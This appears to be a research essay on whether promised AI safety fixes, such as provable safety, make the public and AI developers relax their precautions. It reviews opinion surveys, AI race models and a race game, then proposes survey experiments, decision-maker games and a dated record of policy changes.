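The closest experiment, from a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article on how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and the fourth served as a comparison. One article described only the dangers, another took a hopeful view and highlighted efforts to reduce them, and the third combined the two.

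All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, like the one that regulates medicines. Support was highest on average after the hopeful article, but the differences between articles were not significant. Support for a six-month pause rose most after the frightening article. The promise of provable safety might also affect support for the two policies differently.

The articles differed in tone as well as content, so news of a remedy may not explain the difference. Readers of the hopeful article also tended to think regulation would work, so they may have been picturing effective rules instead of a technical fix. With about 300 people in each group, a comparison of two groups has a margin of error of about ±0.16 standard deviations, which is too wide to rule out a modest fall in support.

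Good news about AI can weaken support for regulation even when the news isn't about safety. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. Someone who learns that AI is more useful than they thought has a reason to accept more risk from it, so the drop in support for regulation need not be complacency. Either way, an experiment on the effect of promising a safety fix has to keep AI's other benefits out of the text participants read.

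Trust in developers may matter too. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that in a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, people who trusted AI companies more supported restrictions less. This is only a correlation, and disliking regulation may lead people to trust companies.

Better evidence on promises by companies comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary programmes run by companies. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. If AI works the same way, one developer's promise of provable safety would do little to weaken demand for a law, but a joint promise by all the leading developers might weaken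 it considerably.

Poll results depend heavily on the alternatives a question offers. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the question offered safety standards as an alternative. Only 6% wanted data centres with no AI rules. The green energy nudge similarly reduced support for a carbon tax, but safety standards are themselves a precaution, so people who switched to them were not rejecting regulation.

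The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause "until safety is proven". People who agree with that accept proof as a reason to end the pause. It would therefore be consistent for them to support a pause less after hearing of a proof, though they could still be wrong about what the proof covered.

### When better safety leads to more risk

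*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of precautions, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

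Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its precautions by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With five teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, each team chooses precautions of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

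Armstrong and colleagues' model has no technical fix, but we can add one. Suppose the fix prevents a share *f* of the disasters that missing precautions would cause. This makes skipping precautions less dangerous, so teams skip more of them. As long as they still take some, the chance of success is (1 − *f*)*µ*/(*en*), which is lower than without the fix. Once they take none, the chance of success depends only on the fix.

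| Share of disasters the fix prevents | Precautions teams choose | Chance of disaster | Chance if teams had kept precautions at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 0.15 | 68% | 48% |
| 40% | 0 | 60% | 36% |
| 60% | 0 | 40% | 24% |

In this version, the fix makes the world safer only if *f* is larger than *µ*/(*en*). This means the fix alone has to protect people better than the teams' precautions did before, and a fix weaker than that makes the world less safe.

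If the fix instead halves the delay that precautions cause, the teams choose precautions of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. Provable safety could have either effect. A verifier that blocks some of the dangerous actions of a carelessly built system is a safety net, which gives developers less reason to take care. Software that writes proofs quickly lets them take precautions with less delay.

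In the model, the risk also depends on what teams know about their capabilities. With the same five teams and no fix, the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 72% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 67% if every team knows the capabilities of all five.

*Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues of the trade-off between safety and performance, in which developers can take more risk even without a rival. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* introduces the model with a hypothetical breakthrough that lets companies align many AI systems, but not all, with little loss of performance. Whether added risk offsets a safety improvement depends on how developers respond. If the improvement halves the danger of any given system, and developers respond by building systems that would have been 50% more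 dangerous without it, the risk still falls by a quarter. It rises only if they build systems that would have been more than twice as dangerous.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* suggests why a sensible developer might offset part of a safety gain. A developer that cares about both safety and usefulness may use some of an improvement in capability to increase safety. By the same reasoning, it may use some of an improvement in safety to increase usefulness. The essay warns that the model fits some decisions poorly, because the political feasibility of a safety measure may not depend mainly on how much usefulness is lost.

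A fix can also start a race by lowering the risk below a threshold. *To regulate or not* (2019) models companies that save money and develop AI faster by ignoring safety, but bear the risk themselves. In a simpler case, two equally skilled companies compete for one prize. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning. A careless company always beats a careful one, but then has a 60% chance of an accident that destroys its prize. Its chance of keeping the prize is therefore only 40%, so it does better by being careful too. If a fix reduces the accident risk to 40%, a careless company that beats a careful one keeps the prize 60% of the time, and carelessness becomes the better choice. Both companies then behave carelessly, and each has a 30% chance of keeping the prize, down from 50% when both were careful.

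A fix can do this kind of harm only if danger is currently holding developers back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models players who keep racing because they fear coming second, however large the shared catastrophe would be. If AI companies behave this way, a fix has no restraint to weaken, and any protection it provides is a gain.

### People in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how much danger restrains people. They paired 338 participants to play companies developing a technology. In each round, a player could choose safe development and move one step, or choose unsafe development and move 1.5 steps with a higher immediate payment. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player who had gone further won 100 units of experimental money,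 which the two split if they tied.

A winner could lose everything to a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60% and 90% versions and found no significant difference. They added the 10% version later. After the first round, unsafe choices were somewhat more common in that version than in the others, but the difference was not significant.

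Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. This suggests that changing the level of danger, as a fix does, might affect developers less than their rivals' behavior does. However, these analyses were exploratory, and both players' past choices affect later ones, so the findings do not establish cause and effect.

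The rules may explain why the level of danger mattered so little. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, one unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize instead of half. That choice adds a setback risk of only 10% in the most dangerous version and about 7% in the 60% version, so it is attractive in both.

The experiment was also small for this purpose. If the pairs were spread evenly, each version had about 57, which is enough to reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.5 standard deviations between pair averages. The result is therefore weak evidence that developers would ignore a fix.

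### The missing survey experiment

A survey experiment could show whether a promised fix makes the public less willing to support AI precautions. Researchers should run it separately for provable safety and brain emulation, because one may sound reassuring and the other disturbing. Each experiment needs four randomly assigned groups, or arms:

- **No AI text.** Participants read only about unrelated subjects.
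- **AI risk alone.** They also read a short account of how people could lose control of advanced AI.
- **Risk and a balanced account of the fix.** For provable safety, this would explain that a proof covers only the stated requirements and assumptions, and that nobody has one for a general-purpose system. For emulation, it would give the likely dates and costs.
- **Risk and a confident account of the fix.** This would use real claims by supporters, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's statement that AI can't do what is provably impossible, or a headline about an "uploaded" fly.

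Researchers should compare the third and fourth groups with the second. The first group shows what the reminder of danger does by itself. Researchers can add neutral facts about computing to the shorter texts so that all the texts are equally long. They should leave out the proposal to make proofs compulsory, since a text that recommends a law may raise support for it. All participants should read the balanced account after answering, so that nobody leaves with an exaggerated idea of the fix.

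A pilot should first check that the risk text worries people, because a fix can't reassure people who aren't concerned. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most power to mobilise them and existential risk the least. The text still has to describe loss of control, because both fixes are meant to prevent it, but it can do so through a concrete accident.

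Researchers can conceal the purpose by advertising a survey on current affairs and placing the AI text among other texts, as Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo did. Participants should then rate four policies separately: compulsory testing, a legal requirement for proof, a six-month pause, and a pause with no fixed end.

Each participant would also decide how much of a real bonus to keep and how much to give to a group campaigning for AI rules, a group funding technical safety research and an unrelated charity. Complacency should reduce gifts to both AI groups, while substitution should move money from the campaign to the research. Finally, participants would estimate how likely the fix is to work and how much of the danger it would remove. Those answers would help distinguish a reasonable change of mind from over-reliance on the fix, but researchers should not adjust the main results for them.

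Conjoint experiments, in which people judge policy packages whose features vary at random, could supplement these ratings. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one across seven countries and found that people generally put safety before innovation and preferred public rules to self-regulation. Adding a promised technical fix to some packages would show whether people accept weaker rules in return for it.

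Researchers should preregister all this, which means publishing the hypotheses, main comparisons and reasons for excluding people before collecting any data.

### How many people it needs

For two equal arms, the number of people needed in each is

*n* = 2(*a* + *b*)²/*d*²

where *d* is the size of effect in standard deviations, *a* depends on how strict the test is, and *b* depends on its power, the chance that it succeeds if the assumption about the true effect is right. The table uses *d* = 0.1, a 5% significance level and 80% power.

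| Aim | *a* | *b* | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a difference of 0.1 SD | 1.960 | 0.842 | 1,570 |
| Show that the effect is within ±0.1 SD, if it is really zero | 1.645 | 1.282 | 1,710 |
| Rule out only a fall of 0.1 SD, if the effect is really zero | 1.645 | 0.842 | 1,240 |

An equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, so *a* is smaller than in an ordinary test, but *b* is larger because both tests have to succeed. With 1,710 people per arm, each experiment needs 6,840 people, and the two experiments together need 13,680. If the true effect were a fall of 0.05 SD, showing that it lay within the limits would take about 4,950 people per arm.

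A change of 0.1 SD on a yes-or-no question can be politically important. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 71% of Americans surveyed in 2023 supported government regulation to slow AI development. A fall of 0.1 SD would lower that support to about 66%.

Researchers can save money by asking participants about their politics and their concern about AI before they read a text. If those answers predict half of the variation in policy support, researchers need only half as many people. Testing several policies requires more people. If researchers make four main comparisons and want to keep the chance of any false positive at 5%, they need about 2,230 people per arm to detect an effect of 0.1 SD, before any reduction from asking those questions first.

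Detecting an effect on donations takes much larger samples. If 15% of people normally give to the campaign, a fall of 0.1 SD would mean losing nearly a quarter of the donors. Detecting the loss of one donor in ten would take about 8,500 people per arm. Policy support should therefore be the main outcome, with donations as a check for large changes in behaviour.

| Result, compared with reading about risk alone | What it would change |
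|---|---|
| Neither account moves any policy by as much as 0.1 SD | Critics would have little reason to cite public complacency, and should study companies and officials instead |
| Only the confident account lowers support | The objection would apply to exaggerated claims, not to research or careful reporting |
| Both accounts lower support | Research announcements would carry a political cost, and campaigners for rules would need to answer them |
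| Support moves from a pause to compulsory proof | The debate would turn to whether the legal requirement protects people as well as a pause |
| Support for precautions rises | News of a fix would seem to act as a warning, and fear of complacency would be a poor reason for silence |
| The estimates are too imprecise to exclude 0.1 SD | Nobody should claim that the effect is absent |

If support fell, the participants' estimates of the fix would show whether they were relying on it too much. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

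### A game for decision-makers

Researchers could test company executives and regulators with an adapted version of Fernández Domingos and Han's race game. Unsafe choices by either player would raise the chance that both lose everything, as in a disaster that spreads beyond the company responsible, whereas in the original only the winner could suffer a setback.

Pairs would play under one of four conditions:

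- no fix
- a fix that certainly prevents half of all disasters
- a fix with an even chance of preventing every disaster and otherwise none
- a fix that certainly prevents half of all disasters, but which the instructions describe only as "proven to work"

The second and third conditions give the same overall chance of disaster for any set of choices. Players who understand the odds and care only about their winnings should behave the same way in both, however much they dislike risk. If they take more risks with the certain fix, the certainty itself is reassuring them. The fourth condition tests whether decision-makers mistake a narrow proof for proof of general safety.

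A solo version of the game, with a reward for finishing quickly, would show whether the reassurance of a fix increases unsafe choices even when players have no rival. If it did, an agreement between companies to stop racing would not be enough. If the increase appeared only when players had a rival, a rule binding every company could address the problem.

Detecting a difference of 0.3 SD between pair averages would take about 174 pairs per condition, or nearly 1,400 people. Recruiting that many decision-makers would be hard but realistic. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised survey of more than a thousand American managers and found that information about AI regulation made them take safety more seriously but reduced their intention to adopt AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) includes an experiment in which AI researchers and members of the public judged an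 imaginary AI project with or without safeguards, so specialists will take part in such studies too.

If a fix that was certain to work made experienced managers careless, regulators would have a reason to keep existing safeguards when a company adopts one. If only the vague description "proven" made managers careless, regulators could require companies to state what a proof covers. If neither had an effect, the argument that fixes weaken precaution would need evidence from actual decisions.

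### A dated record of real decisions

Researchers could collect that evidence by recording each time an AI company, legislature or government agency relaxes, tightens or reconsiders a precaution. Each entry would give the date, the old and new wording, any budget change, the stated reasons and whether anyone cited a fix that did not yet exist. It would also note when the fix was expected, so that researchers could later check whether it had arrived.

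*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) provides a model for this work. It turns eight commitments into 30 indicators and scores 16 companies on each, with evidence for all 480 scores and a cut-off date for the information used. Two people should code each entry in the new record without knowing the other's answer.

One early entry would be Anthropic's May 2025 revision of the policy that sets out its safety commitments. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), outside observers thought the revision weakened several commitments, and no external body could demand a justification. The entry would count as evidence of reliance on a future fix only if Anthropic's documents gave such a fix as a reason for the change, because a weaker commitment could have many other causes, including competition.

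Counting only the cases where decision-makers relax a precaution can mislead, so the test should also record cases where they tighten one. If they cited a future fix in 10 of 40 relaxations and 9 of 40 tightenings, future fixes would appear to be a common theme in AI policy, with no particular link to relaxation. If the counts were 20 and 4 instead, the link would be worth investigating, though companies might still be citing the fix to excuse a decision they had already made.

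Minutes and drafts could help show whether the promise of a fix caused officials to weaken a precaution or only gave them an excuse. The strongest evidence would be a stricter rule that officials dropped because of the fix and restored when the fix ran late. Several such cases would justify requiring governments and companies to plan for the possibility that the fix fails, and to include a precaution that returns automatically if the fix misses its date. If researchers found no such cases, even with internal records as well as public statements, critics would have to treat the effect on AI decision-makers as unproven, however plausible it seemed from the games.
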